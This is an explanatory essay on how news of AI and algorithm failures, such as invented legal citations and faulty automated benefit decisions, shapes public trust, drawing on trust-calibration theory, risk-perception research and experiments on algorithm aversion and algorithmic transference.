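# How publicized AI failures shape public trust and its calibration

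## Trust, reliability, and what one reported failure can show

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a court brief citing decisions that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had made up. A year later an AI-written summary at the top of Google's search results recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce. News of both errors reached many people who had used neither product and gave them some reason to reconsider how much to trust AI. The question is whether such news makes people's idea of how often AI systems are right more or less accurate.

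### The basic terms

Engineers and psychologists developed much of the vocabulary before chatbots existed, for autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, brought it together. It treats trust as an attitude, a person's sense that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. For an AI system, trust is a person's or institution's expectation that the system will give correct or safe results when someone relies on it.

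Reliance is a behaviour. A lawyer who pastes a chatbot's citation into a brief relies on the chatbot, even if the lawyer would tell a pollster they don't trust it. Lee and See place trust in the middle of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions, and other factors can break that chain. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also matter. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it, so a study cannot treat a measure of one as a measure of the other.

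Reliability is how often a system is in fact right, or safe, on a stated kind of task. The reliability of ChatGPT, for example, can't be measured until someone specifies what people are asking it to do.

Calibration is the agreement between how reliable people think a system is and how reliable it is. It fails when people overtrust a system, expecting more of it than its reliability warrants, or undertrust it, expecting less. In one case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See, who call undertrust "distrust", give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost whatever benefit the machines offered.

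Discrimination is the ability to trust a system more where it is right and less where it is wrong. Lee and See distinguish three aspects of this: how closely trust matches differences in capability ("resolution"), whether it applies to particular functions or to the whole machine ("functional specificity"), and whether it changes when the machine's capability changes ("temporal specificity").

### Why being right on average is not enough

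Suppose an AI system gets 90% of history questions and 50% of legal citations right, and a user asks for the two equally often. The system is right 70% of the time overall, so a user who places 70% trust in every answer is perfectly calibrated on average. But this user can't tell good answers from bad ones. They undertrust the history answers by 20 points and overtrust the citations by 20 points, and the two errors cancel out in the average.

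A user who trusts every answer equally can't use that trust to decide which ones to check. Suppose 50 of a system's 100 answers are about history, with 5 wrong, and 50 are citations, with 25 wrong. A user who has 70% trust in every answer, and acts on anything they trust above 60%, will act on all 100 and accept 30 errors. If they require 80% trust, they will check all 100, and the system will have saved them no work. A second user has 90% trust in the history answers and 50% in the citations. Under either rule, this user accepts the history answers and checks the 50 citations, so only 5 errors get through if the checks work. Both users have an average trust of 70%, so a poll asking how much they trust the system could easily record the same answer from each.

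The Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting, does separate the two users. It is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The first user scores 0.21 and the second 0.17.

An entirely accurate news story about an invented citation can still do harm here. Suppose the first user reads it and cuts their trust from 70% to 50% for everything the system produces. Their trust is now exactly right for citations but 40 points too low for history, and their Brier score has worsened from 0.21 to 0.25. The story gave them good reason to doubt the system's citations, but they applied that doubt to everything. If they had lowered their trust only for citations, they would have matched the second user on that half of their questions, with no change on the other half.

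Even the second user can sort answers only by subject. Half of the citations are real, but trusting each one at 50% doesn't help the user identify which.

### What one error is evidence of

A separate difficulty is how the error came to light. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that a system gets 1% or 9% of its answers wrong. They check one answer at random and find it wrong. That result is nine times as likely if the error rate is 9% as if it is 1%, so this one error should raise the probability they give to the higher rate from 50% to 90%.

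Suppose instead that they hear on the news that the system made at least one error among a million answers. This was practically certain under both the 1% and 9% hypotheses (even at 1%, the chance of a million correct answers in a row is about 1 in 10 to the power 4,365), so the probability of the worse rate stays at 50%.

Between the two cases the evidence drains away quickly, assuming that errors strike independently of one another:

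| Answers among which at least one error turned up | Chance of this if the error rate is 1% | Chance of this if the error rate is 9% | Resulting probability that the rate is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 61% | 86% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

A widely used AI system belongs in the bottom row, or well below it. Reporters and people who post screenshots look for wrong answers or pass on those that somebody else found, so the answers they publicize are not a random sample. A longer list of failures does not fix this by itself. The error count, or number of known failures, rises when more people use a system and when more people look for its mistakes. The error rate is that count divided by the total number of uses, which news stories seldom report.

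A single reported failure can still establish that a kind of error exists. Suppose a system either never invents a court case or does so once in 10,000 answers. One confirmed invention, even among a million answers, rules out the first possibility. Someone who had assumed that a computer might overlook a case but would never make one up, with a plausible name and docket number, should therefore change their mind after one example.

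A single reported failure can also show how much harm a system can do when it fails, which an error rate doesn't measure. Two systems may each fail once in a thousand uses, but one may do far more harm per failure.

A failure that reaches the public has also passed whatever checks its operator had in place. Across millions of uses, even careful review will miss some subtle mistakes, so one such mistake is only weak evidence that the checks were poor. But if a minute's search would have caught the mistake, probably nobody looked, and it is fair to trust that operator less, whatever one thinks of the software.

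### Slovic on the fragility of trust

People do not usually work through odds when they read the news. In the best-known account of what happens instead, *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust builds slowly and can be "destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". He reasoned that failures tend to be definite incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while successes are hard to single out. It is hard to say, for example, how many good events one safe day at a nuclear power station amounts to. People also pay more attention to bad news.

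Slovic and three colleagues gave participants 45 statements about the management of a nuclear plant, some positive and some negative, and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, compared the average ratings from that study. On a scale from -7 to +7, negative statements averaged -4.73 and positive ones only +3.07.

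Reacting more strongly to failure than to success can be correct. For the person choosing between error rates of 1% and 9%, one wrong answer, drawn at random, raises the probability of the worse rate from 50% to 90%, while one correct answer lowers it only to about 48%. Canceling a single error takes roughly 26 correct answers in a row, because a correct answer is very likely under either rate. A person who reacts far more strongly to failure may therefore be reasoning well if the failure was drawn at random, but the same reaction is a mistake if somebody picked the failure for its newsworthiness.

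Slovic had earlier connected the reaction to what an accident suggests is coming, an idea that goes back to *Perception of risk* (1987) and that risk researchers call signal value. A train wreck that kills many people may disturb society little beyond the victims' families and friends, since people are familiar with trains and how they crash. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that nobody properly understands or controls the technology and that worse accidents will follow. In terms of the odds above, the train wreck is one more error from a system whose error rate is already familiar, while the reactor accident bears on the more basic question of whether the people in charge know the rate.

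The main objection to the asymmetry is that Slovic tested it on nuclear power, which many people already disliked. If people accept news that fits their existing attitudes and discount news that does not, bad news about nuclear power will have a large effect mainly because it fits those attitudes. To test this, Eiser and White wrote six positive and six negative items and attributed them either to the nuclear industry or to the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. The negative items had the larger effect for nuclear power, while the positive items had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals.

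This apparent refutation is less useful for thinking about publicized failures, which are single events, because the reversal owed much to policies, such as a rule about how a company selects its staff. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) reports that good policies in the pharmaceutical industry moved trust more than bad ones, but that single bad events still moved trust more than good ones in both industries.

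Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones, but raised the possibility that prior beliefs explained the difference. *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* describes an experiment with 393 student nurses in which negative information about risk lowered trust only among those who had little to begin with, and positive information raised it only among those who already had plenty. This evidence suggests that one shocking story is unlikely to lower everyone's trust equally.

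### Social amplification

Slovic's account mostly concerns the individual reader. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) tried to describe how reporters, regulators, campaigners, experts and friends affect the message before it reaches that reader. They began by asking why some hazards that experts rate as minor provoke enormous public reactions, while others that experts rate as serious provoke hardly any.

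Kasperson and colleagues borrow their answer from communications engineering. An event sends out signals, and each person or organization that receives them acts as a "station" that filters the signals, interprets them, attaches values to them and sends on an altered version. Amplification can happen while information travels and again when people and institutions respond. Kasperson and colleagues single out four features of the information that can increase amplification: how much of it there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it calls to mind. They doubt that balanced coverage helps much, because reassurance may not undo the effect of a frightening claim in the same article.

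The responses then have effects of their own, which spread from the people directly involved to the company, then to the industry and sometimes to other technologies. The paper's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation was, by the paper's estimate, unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power, and may have made people warier of chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. The response also created physical danger, because operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and shutting down and starting up are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

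The process also runs in reverse, which is called attenuation. Indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt were all well-documented dangers that drew comparatively little public interest. An AI system's mundane mistakes, such as a wrong date in a summary that nobody checks, could plausibly be overlooked in the same way.

The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected that the framework treats experts' estimate of a risk as correct and everyone else's view as a distortion of it. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) reviews the dispute. The 1988 paper denied that there is any "true" risk set apart from a socially "distorted" one, but the puzzle it set out to explain depends on comparing public alarm with expert assessment, so the objection has some force. Jerry Busby and colleagues replied by dropping the question of who is right and studying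 how groups come to see one another's reactions as excessive or complacent.

The drawback of that reply is that, without an independent standard, nobody can say whether a reaction was too large. The 2022 review mentions a study of the American opioid crisis in which the framework helped researchers organize the history but not judge whether society had responded appropriately. For AI, such a standard is partly available. Researchers can measure how often a system errs on a stated task and compare the result with what people expect, but they have no comparable measure of how angry a person ought to be at a company that released the system too early.

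### Polls, experiments and records

Researchers have three main ways to study how people respond to a failure. None of them measures how often the system is right, so researchers also need to test that to support any claim about calibration.

Polls taken before and after an event show whether stated opinion changed under the coverage people actually saw. J. Richard Eiser and two colleagues happened to send out a survey about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and they contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown both to an existing plant about 16 kilometres from the respondents and to any new one. But the shift was modest, and people's attitudes before the accident strongly predicted their attitudes after it. Since the worst accident in the history of nuclear power changed these attitudes so little, a claim that a chatbot's mistake caused a large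 and lasting change in opinion would need strong evidence.

In such polls, other events between the two dates can also affect people's answers. When a failure makes the news midway through a survey, analysts can shorten the interval by comparing people who answered just before with people who answered just after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández set out the assumptions behind this design in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*. It works only if the date of a person's interview is unrelated to their opinions. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference*, a 2026 University of California thesis, examines one way this can go wrong. If interviewers work through a country region by region, the people interviewed before and after the event live in different places, and an ordinary regional difference can be mistaken for an effect of the news.

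Survey experiments deal with that problem by showing randomly chosen groups different texts and comparing their answers, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the texts. But the setting is artificial. Participants read a story because somebody asked them to, usually once, and answer minutes later, so it is hard to tell from their answers how they will feel in a month or whether they would have come across the story at all. The wording of the questions also matters. Slovic's participants, who were not in an experiment of this kind, said how much each event *would* change their trust, and people are not always good at predicting their own reactions. Changes in trust also do not carry over fully to what people intend to do; among the student nurses, the pattern for intentions was similar but weaker.

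Records of behaviour, such as sales, usage logs and court filings, come closest to measuring reliance, and they don't require asking people how they feel. Kasperson and colleagues cite a case from the 1980s in which Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, because of bacterial contamination. French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption fell by more than 25% across all producers.

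A record of what people bought or used doesn't show their reasons. Customers who stopped buying French cheese may have believed that it was contaminated too, or may not have known which country theirs came from. Records of AI use are more ambiguous, because people can keep using a tool but change how they use it. If the number of users holds steady after a scandal, they may trust the system as much as before, or they may have started checking every answer.

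## Experiments in which people watch an algorithm make mistakes

A laboratory experiment can remove some of that ambiguity, because the researchers know which mistakes each participant has seen and can make a bad choice cost money. The best-known experiments of this kind are the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The paper's title is now the usual name for losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. The algorithms in these studies were statistical formulas, far simpler than a chatbot, that made forecasts from a handful of facts.

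### Betting on a formula or on yourself

In three of the studies, participants played admissions officers at a business school. They read a real past student's test scores, interview quality, work experience and other details, then estimated how well that student had done, as a percentile of the class. In the other two, participants ranked American states from 1 to 50 by how many airline passengers departed from each in 2011, using facts such as the state's population and how many major airports it had. For each task the researchers built a statistical model that used the same information as the participants.

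The largest study used the airline task and randomly assigned 1,036 participants to four groups. One group watched the model forecast ten states and saw the right answer after each. Another group made their own ten forecasts and saw the right answers. A third group saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group skipped this round. Everyone then made one paid forecast, worth $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Before making it, they chose whether their own estimate or the model's would determine the bonus.

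*Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the raw data, gives how many people in each group bet on the model. The confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from the original paper.

| What the group had seen | People | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 267 | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
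| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 255 | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model at work bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. The difference is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.32, on a scale of effect size where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people less likely to bet on themselves.

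Participants who bet on their own forecasts typically earned less than they would have by betting on the model's. The model's paid forecasts missed by 4.3 ranks on average and the participants' by 8.3, so a typical participant would have earned 49 cents with the model and 30 cents with their own estimate. Averaged over a whole group, the loss was smaller, because seeing the model changed the bet of only about one person in seven. In the business-school task, the model's lead was narrower, with an average error of about 22 percentiles compared with the participants' 27, but betting on it still paid more.

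Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human. Even these people were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller of the two airline studies this difference could have been due to chance.

### Did people punish identical mistakes differently?

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms more quickly than in humans who make the same mistake. The humans' errors in their experiments were usually larger, so participants did not see identical mistakes. They reason that if small errors reduced support for the model while larger ones barely reduced support for the human, equal errors would presumably reduce support for the model more.

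One objection is that in four of the five studies participants chose between the model and themselves, and people may forgive themselves more readily than others. In the other study, they chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier. Watching the model still made them less likely to choose it. But watching the stranger also lowered their confidence in the stranger, whereas participants who saw their own performance had not reliably lost confidence in themselves.

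Later studies comparing people's reactions to the same errors by humans and algorithms have had mixed results. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 participants, who judged an algorithm's errors more harshly than a human's. The bias depended on whether people thought a human or an algorithm normally did the job, and describing the algorithm as the conventional choice helped to offset it. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) describes four experiments. In two of them, participants avoided a person who had made an obvious mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one. One of those experiments used a large language model. The evidence that people avoid an algorithm after seeing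 it fail is therefore stronger than the evidence that they treat algorithms more harshly than humans.

### Better estimates and worse choices

The first business-school study also asked people how often they thought the model's forecasts and their own came within five percentiles of the truth. The bonuses suggest that the model's did so about 18% of the time and the participants' about 14%. People who had seen neither perform estimated 47% for the model and 37% for themselves, so they greatly overtrusted both but correctly expected the model to do better.

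People who had watched only the model put it at 28% and themselves at 33%. Their estimate of the model was now much better calibrated, but their estimate of themselves had barely changed. As a result, they wrongly ranked themselves above the model, which was the comparison they needed for the bet. The same could happen when people hear a lot about an AI system's errors but little about the errors of whoever would otherwise do the work.

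That can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw both forecasters rated the model slightly higher, at 37% against 32%, but avoided it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that when people felt equally confident in the two, most bet on the human.

One common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect and treat any error as a sign that something is fundamentally wrong. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* calls this expectation the "perfect automation schema". Expectations were high in the large airline study, where the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and it ranked 6. But participants also expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2, so they overestimated their own performance as well as the model's.

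Dietvorst later worked with Soaham Bharti on a different explanation, which Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* summarizes. It holds that people who choose a human forecaster are gambling. They accept that the human will sometimes be very wrong because they think a human has a better chance of being almost exactly right. The 2015 results don't fit this explanation well, because every group asked about both forecasters thought the model was more likely to make a perfect forecast. Even among people who expected more perfect forecasts from the model than from themselves, seeing it perform reduced the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%.

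### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments appear to contradict all this. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. They then calculated the weight each person had put on the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice that he weighs 163 and revises the guess to 153, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

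In one experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People who believed it came from an algorithm gave the advice a weight of 0.45, and those who believed it came from other people gave it 0.30 (d = 0.42). The pattern held when people predicted where songs would place on the Billboard chart (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26, d = 0.44). When asked to predict the attraction result, 119 researchers expected, on average, that people would prefer human advice.

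The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback on how accurate the algorithm was. To check this, they repeated the control condition of the airline task, in which nobody sees the model perform. Participants bet on the algorithm 66% of the time when the alternative was their own estimate, and 88% of the time when it was another participant's. People in the original control groups had also either preferred the model or been roughly indifferent. So people often start out willing to use an algorithm, and the 2015 experiments show what happens when they see it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues reasonably object that other researchers cite those experiments as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

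People who give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's may still give it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, so adopting it completely would have been the most accurate policy. Participants gave it a weight of 0.34, which was more than they gave a single stranger's advice but far below the weight of 1 that represents full adoption. Seventy American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the general public's.

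*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants did not generally use human advice more than automated advice. After a piece of bad advice, however, they reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice.

### Algorithms that learn, and forecasts people can adjust

Participants in the 2015 studies thought the model was better than a human at weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes. If this belief is why people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, they should keep confidence in one that visibly improves. Berger and colleagues tested this in *Watch Me Improve* (2021). People relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. Their reliance on the two differed once they were familiar with an adviser and had seen it err, but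 showing them that the adviser could learn offset this effect.

In *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, Sun and Cryder (2020) found a reversal when a written scenario described a human and an algorithm that had both corrected the same errors. People kept trusting the algorithm but lost confidence in the human. This makes sense if they expect a corrected program to stay corrected. The belief that algorithms cannot learn may also help explain why, in the four experiments of *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), people generalized more widely from an AI's error than from a human's.

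Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts can also make them willing to use it again. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast high school students' results on a mathematics test and told them that a model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose to use them. They changed the forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average, and they earned more because they stayed close to the model's forecasts. In a later study in the same paper, people who could make adjustments did not lose confidence in the algorithm after seeing it err.

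Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested the same idea with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The share of participants who chose the model rose from 51% when they couldn't change its forecasts to 74% when they could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles. This effect is smaller than in the original study (a d of roughly 0.55 against 1.05, both converted from the percentages). Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used each piece of information, but the charts made no significant difference to whether people chose it (64% with them, 60% without).

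Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways of reducing algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting, such as telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful, had the largest effect, at 0.55.

### How well the findings have held up

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large airline study as a replication because they had seen weaker results in some similar unpublished studies and wanted to make sure that their first airline result was not a fluke. Müller-Trede and colleagues included a direct replication of what they call an influential study of algorithm aversion, and their results suggest that obvious mistakes contribute to the aversion found there. If so, people may care less about an algorithm's average error than about whether it makes mistakes that anyone can spot.

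The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that people prefer human judgment. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favored AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. When either condition was not met, they favored humans (d = 0.50). *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer research, found an average preference for humans of 0.21. That preference nearly disappeared in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic experiments. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these reviews with 943 effect sizes, concludes that customers may be skeptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but do value their performance.

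These averages compare responses to AI with responses to humans. They don't test the central result of 2015, for which Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had watched an algorithm perform with people who had not. Someone can prefer AI at first and still abandon it quickly after a mistake, so the averages could show no aversion even if it remains strong among people who have just seen a failure.

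Researchers disagree partly because they define algorithm aversion differently. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some use the term only when people reject an algorithm that is recognizably the better option, while others count any basic disapproval. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies it to any failure to follow correct algorithmic advice. By that measure, aversion occurred in 45% of cases among the American public and 44% among participants from the West Point military academy, and it was more common than accepting wrong advice. But some of these participants may simply have been sure of their first answer, as the paper acknowledges. They might have ignored a human adviser too.

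Results also depend on the measure used. In an experiment on clinical advice, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that people took longer to accept an algorithm's advice than a human's but agreed with it just as often. Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 in *Human Trust in AI* and concluded that neither aversion nor appreciation describes the results well, because people underuse good systems and overrely on poor ones.

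### Late errors and serious errors

Most of this work treats errors as interchangeable. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied how serious an error was and when it occurred. Their 364 participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children, and went through 14 images with an AI classifier. In most groups, the classifier flagged one harmless image as dangerous and classified the other 13 correctly, while in the rest it made no mistakes. The mistake came on the first image, on the last or at a random point. A separate panel had rated the severity of each possible mistake in advance. After going through the images, all participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

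Trust averaged 3.03 after a severe mistake and 3.27 after a minor one. It averaged 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. Severity made a much larger difference when the mistake came on the last image, where trust was 2.72 after a severe mistake and 3.35 after a minor one.

Freel and colleagues report the same effect size for the timing and severity of a mistake, a partial eta squared of 0.04 (roughly, the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in trust that a factor accounts for). The test statistics printed beside those figures instead imply about 0.06 for timing and 0.01 for severity. This comparison is biased toward timing because the timing factor includes the contrast between seeing a mistake and seeing none. People who saw no mistake were also counted in the high- or low-severity groups, which dilutes the effect of severity. Without the error-free groups,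 the evidence for the two effects is almost equally strong (p = 0.047 for timing and 0.043 for severity), and the evidence that timing and severity reinforce each other weakens to p = 0.08.

The experiment therefore leaves the comparison unresolved. The averages suggest that lateness alone does little harm to trust, since a minor error at the very end left trust no lower than usual. An earlier robot experiment by Rossi and colleagues, which Freel and colleagues cite, found that severe errors did more damage at the beginning, so how much a late error matters may depend on the setting.

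Freel and colleagues also argue that late, severe errors matter more in military work than in social media. In the military setting, trust after such an error was 0.85 points lower than in the error-free group, a significant difference. In the social media setting, it was 0.55 points lower, which was not significant. But finding a significant difference in only one setting does not show that the settings differ, and the overall analysis found no significant effect of context.

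Every participant who saw a mistake saw the same record, 13 right out of 14. It is reasonable to rely less on a classifier whose mistakes are dangerous, but harder to justify trusting it less because its one mistake came last. That would make sense if the system were deteriorating, though a single image is very little evidence of that.

### A track record and a headline

No one in these experiments learned of an algorithm's mistakes from the news. The 2015 participants who watched the model saw 10 or 15 of its forecasts, drawn at random, each shown with the correct answer. Those in the classifier experiment saw 13 successes for every failure. A newspaper reader who learns that a chatbot invented a court case sees only the failure, which is much weaker evidence of how often the system errs than a random sample. Reporters also seldom mention how often lawyers make citation errors without AI.

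It is hard to say whether people react more or less strongly to news of an AI failure than to a mistake they watch in an experiment. News readers don't see the model's track record, which might have reassured them, but a good record did little to reassure participants who saw the model outperform them. Readers may also react less to a stranger's misfortune than participants did to a mistake they watched while deciding where to put their own money.

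## News stories about faulty government benefit systems

In 2016 Arkansas started using an algorithm to work out how many hours of home care to give people with disabilities. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and spent most of her waking hours in a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours a week. The algorithm cut this to 32, and the state gave her no explanation or chance to object. Michigan used an automated system to wrongly charge tens of thousands of people with fraud and take millions of dollars from their wages and tax refunds. Lindsay Perry was 30 weeks pregnant and on bed rest when Michigan accused her husband Justin, who had lost his job as a chef, of unemployment fraud through this system. The couple was fined $10,000, lost three years of tax refunds and their van, and filed for bankruptcy. Michigan eventually reversed the charge and paid back $6,000.

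*The Verge* reported Dobbs's story in 2018, and *Time* reported the Perrys' in 2020. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes experiments based on these and similar articles. The experiments tested what readers conclude about other algorithms, in places where nothing has gone wrong.

### Changing who made the mistake

Each experiment used two versions of the same story, one in which an algorithm had made the mistakes and one in which "a person" had. Participants read one version, then rated how likely another algorithm (or another person) doing similar work for a different government was to make mistakes too, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Longoni and colleagues call the result algorithmic transference, the tendency to generalize more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people. Algorithm aversion, by contrast,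 concerns the algorithm that made the mistake.

"Algorithmic Transference: People Overgeneralize Failures of AI in the Government" reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. The first three stayed closest to the published news articles.

| Study | Participants | Failure in the story | What they rated | Rating after an algorithm failed | Rating after a person failed | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
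| 1a | 205 online workers | Care hours in Arkansas | Disability benefits in Kentucky | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 1b | 300 people matched to the US population | Universal Credit, a British benefit | Social Security benefits in Arkansas | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 1c | 202 people with a background in computing or high tech | Fraud charges in Michigan | Fraud checks in their own state | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |

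A d of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human version about 60% of the time. People with technical backgrounds showed the same gap as everyone else.

Longoni and colleagues excluded residents of the states named in the stories because they might have known that an algorithm had actually caused the failure. A replication that recruited only residents of Arkansas, one of those states, gave the same result.

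Some of the human versions are hard to believe. In the Universal Credit story, one poorly trained person miscalculated payments for claimants across Britain and pushed them into hunger. A reader might blame that on one disastrous hire, but can easily imagine a national computer system going wrong and another one going wrong too. So part of the gap between the human and computer versions may arise because computer systems normally affect far more people than one employee does.

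### Do people think algorithms are all alike?

Longoni and colleagues explain the gap with research on social groups. People tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as more alike than members of their own, and algorithms are an outside group for everyone. If algorithms seem alike, one algorithm's failure seems informative about the others.

Study 2 tested this with 502 people. To give both groups the same starting error rate, it first told them that 35 to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations across the United States are inaccurate. One group then read that a state review had found most of a Michigan algorithm's calculations to be wrong, and the other read the same about a Michigan employee. The gap between the groups was larger than before, at 5.44 against 4.77 (d = 0.55). Participants also rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing such work around the country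 were likely to be. Algorithms scored 5.60 and people scored 4.46.

Longoni and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap was due to differences in perceived similarity. The analysis attributed 0.48 of the 0.67 points to similarity, and the rest was small enough to be chance. It attributed almost none of the gap to whether people blamed the failure on internal or external causes. But participants rated similarity after they had predicted the next failure, so some may have described algorithms as alike because they had just answered as if they were.

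Participants also took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, with three possible answers to each question. They averaged 9.9 correct answers, compared with 5.3 expected from guessing. Higher and lower scorers showed the same gap. This is not very surprising, because someone can understand algorithms without knowing whether Michigan and Arkansas bought theirs from the same company, which is what participants would have needed to know here.

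Study 3 gave some participants that kind of information by telling them that different states hire different contractors, so the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Among participants who didn't read this, the ratings were 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. Among those who did, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, too close to count as a difference. This is better evidence than the mediation analysis because participants were randomly assigned to read the extra passage. However, the passage was very blunt. Participants read that it would be hard to put these algorithms in one homogeneous group, and moments later had to judge one algorithm by another.

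*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* attributes a similar result to the belief that AI can't learn from its errors. That belief explains only why people expect the Michigan system to repeat its mistake. To expect the same from a system in Arkansas, they must also think the two systems have something in common.

Not everyone generalized in this way. In Study 4 (400 participants), the gap grew with people's discomfort with new technology. It was statistically clear only for those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point discomfort scale, where the average score was 3.41.

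Human oversight removed the gap. In Study 5, people who had read about a failed algorithm in Michigan rated the chance of errors in Ohio at 5.39 if Ohio's algorithm would decide alone, but at 4.30 if it would only assist a person who made the final decision. People who had read about a human failure gave a human employee a similar rating, 4.60. Whether oversight deserves that much confidence depends on what the overseer does, as the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* showed.

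### What people expected before they read the story

Everyone in these experiments read about a failure. Without a comparison group that read about a benefits office working normally, the ratings can't show how much the story changed people's expectations. If people already thought algorithms were worse than humans at calculating benefits, they might have rated another algorithm at 5.32 and another person at 4.84 without learning anything from the article.

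Study 3 partly answers this objection, since a general dislike of algorithms shouldn't shrink when people hear that algorithms differ from one another. The error rate given to participants in Study 2 helps less, because it covered all benefit calculations and didn't separate software errors from staff errors.

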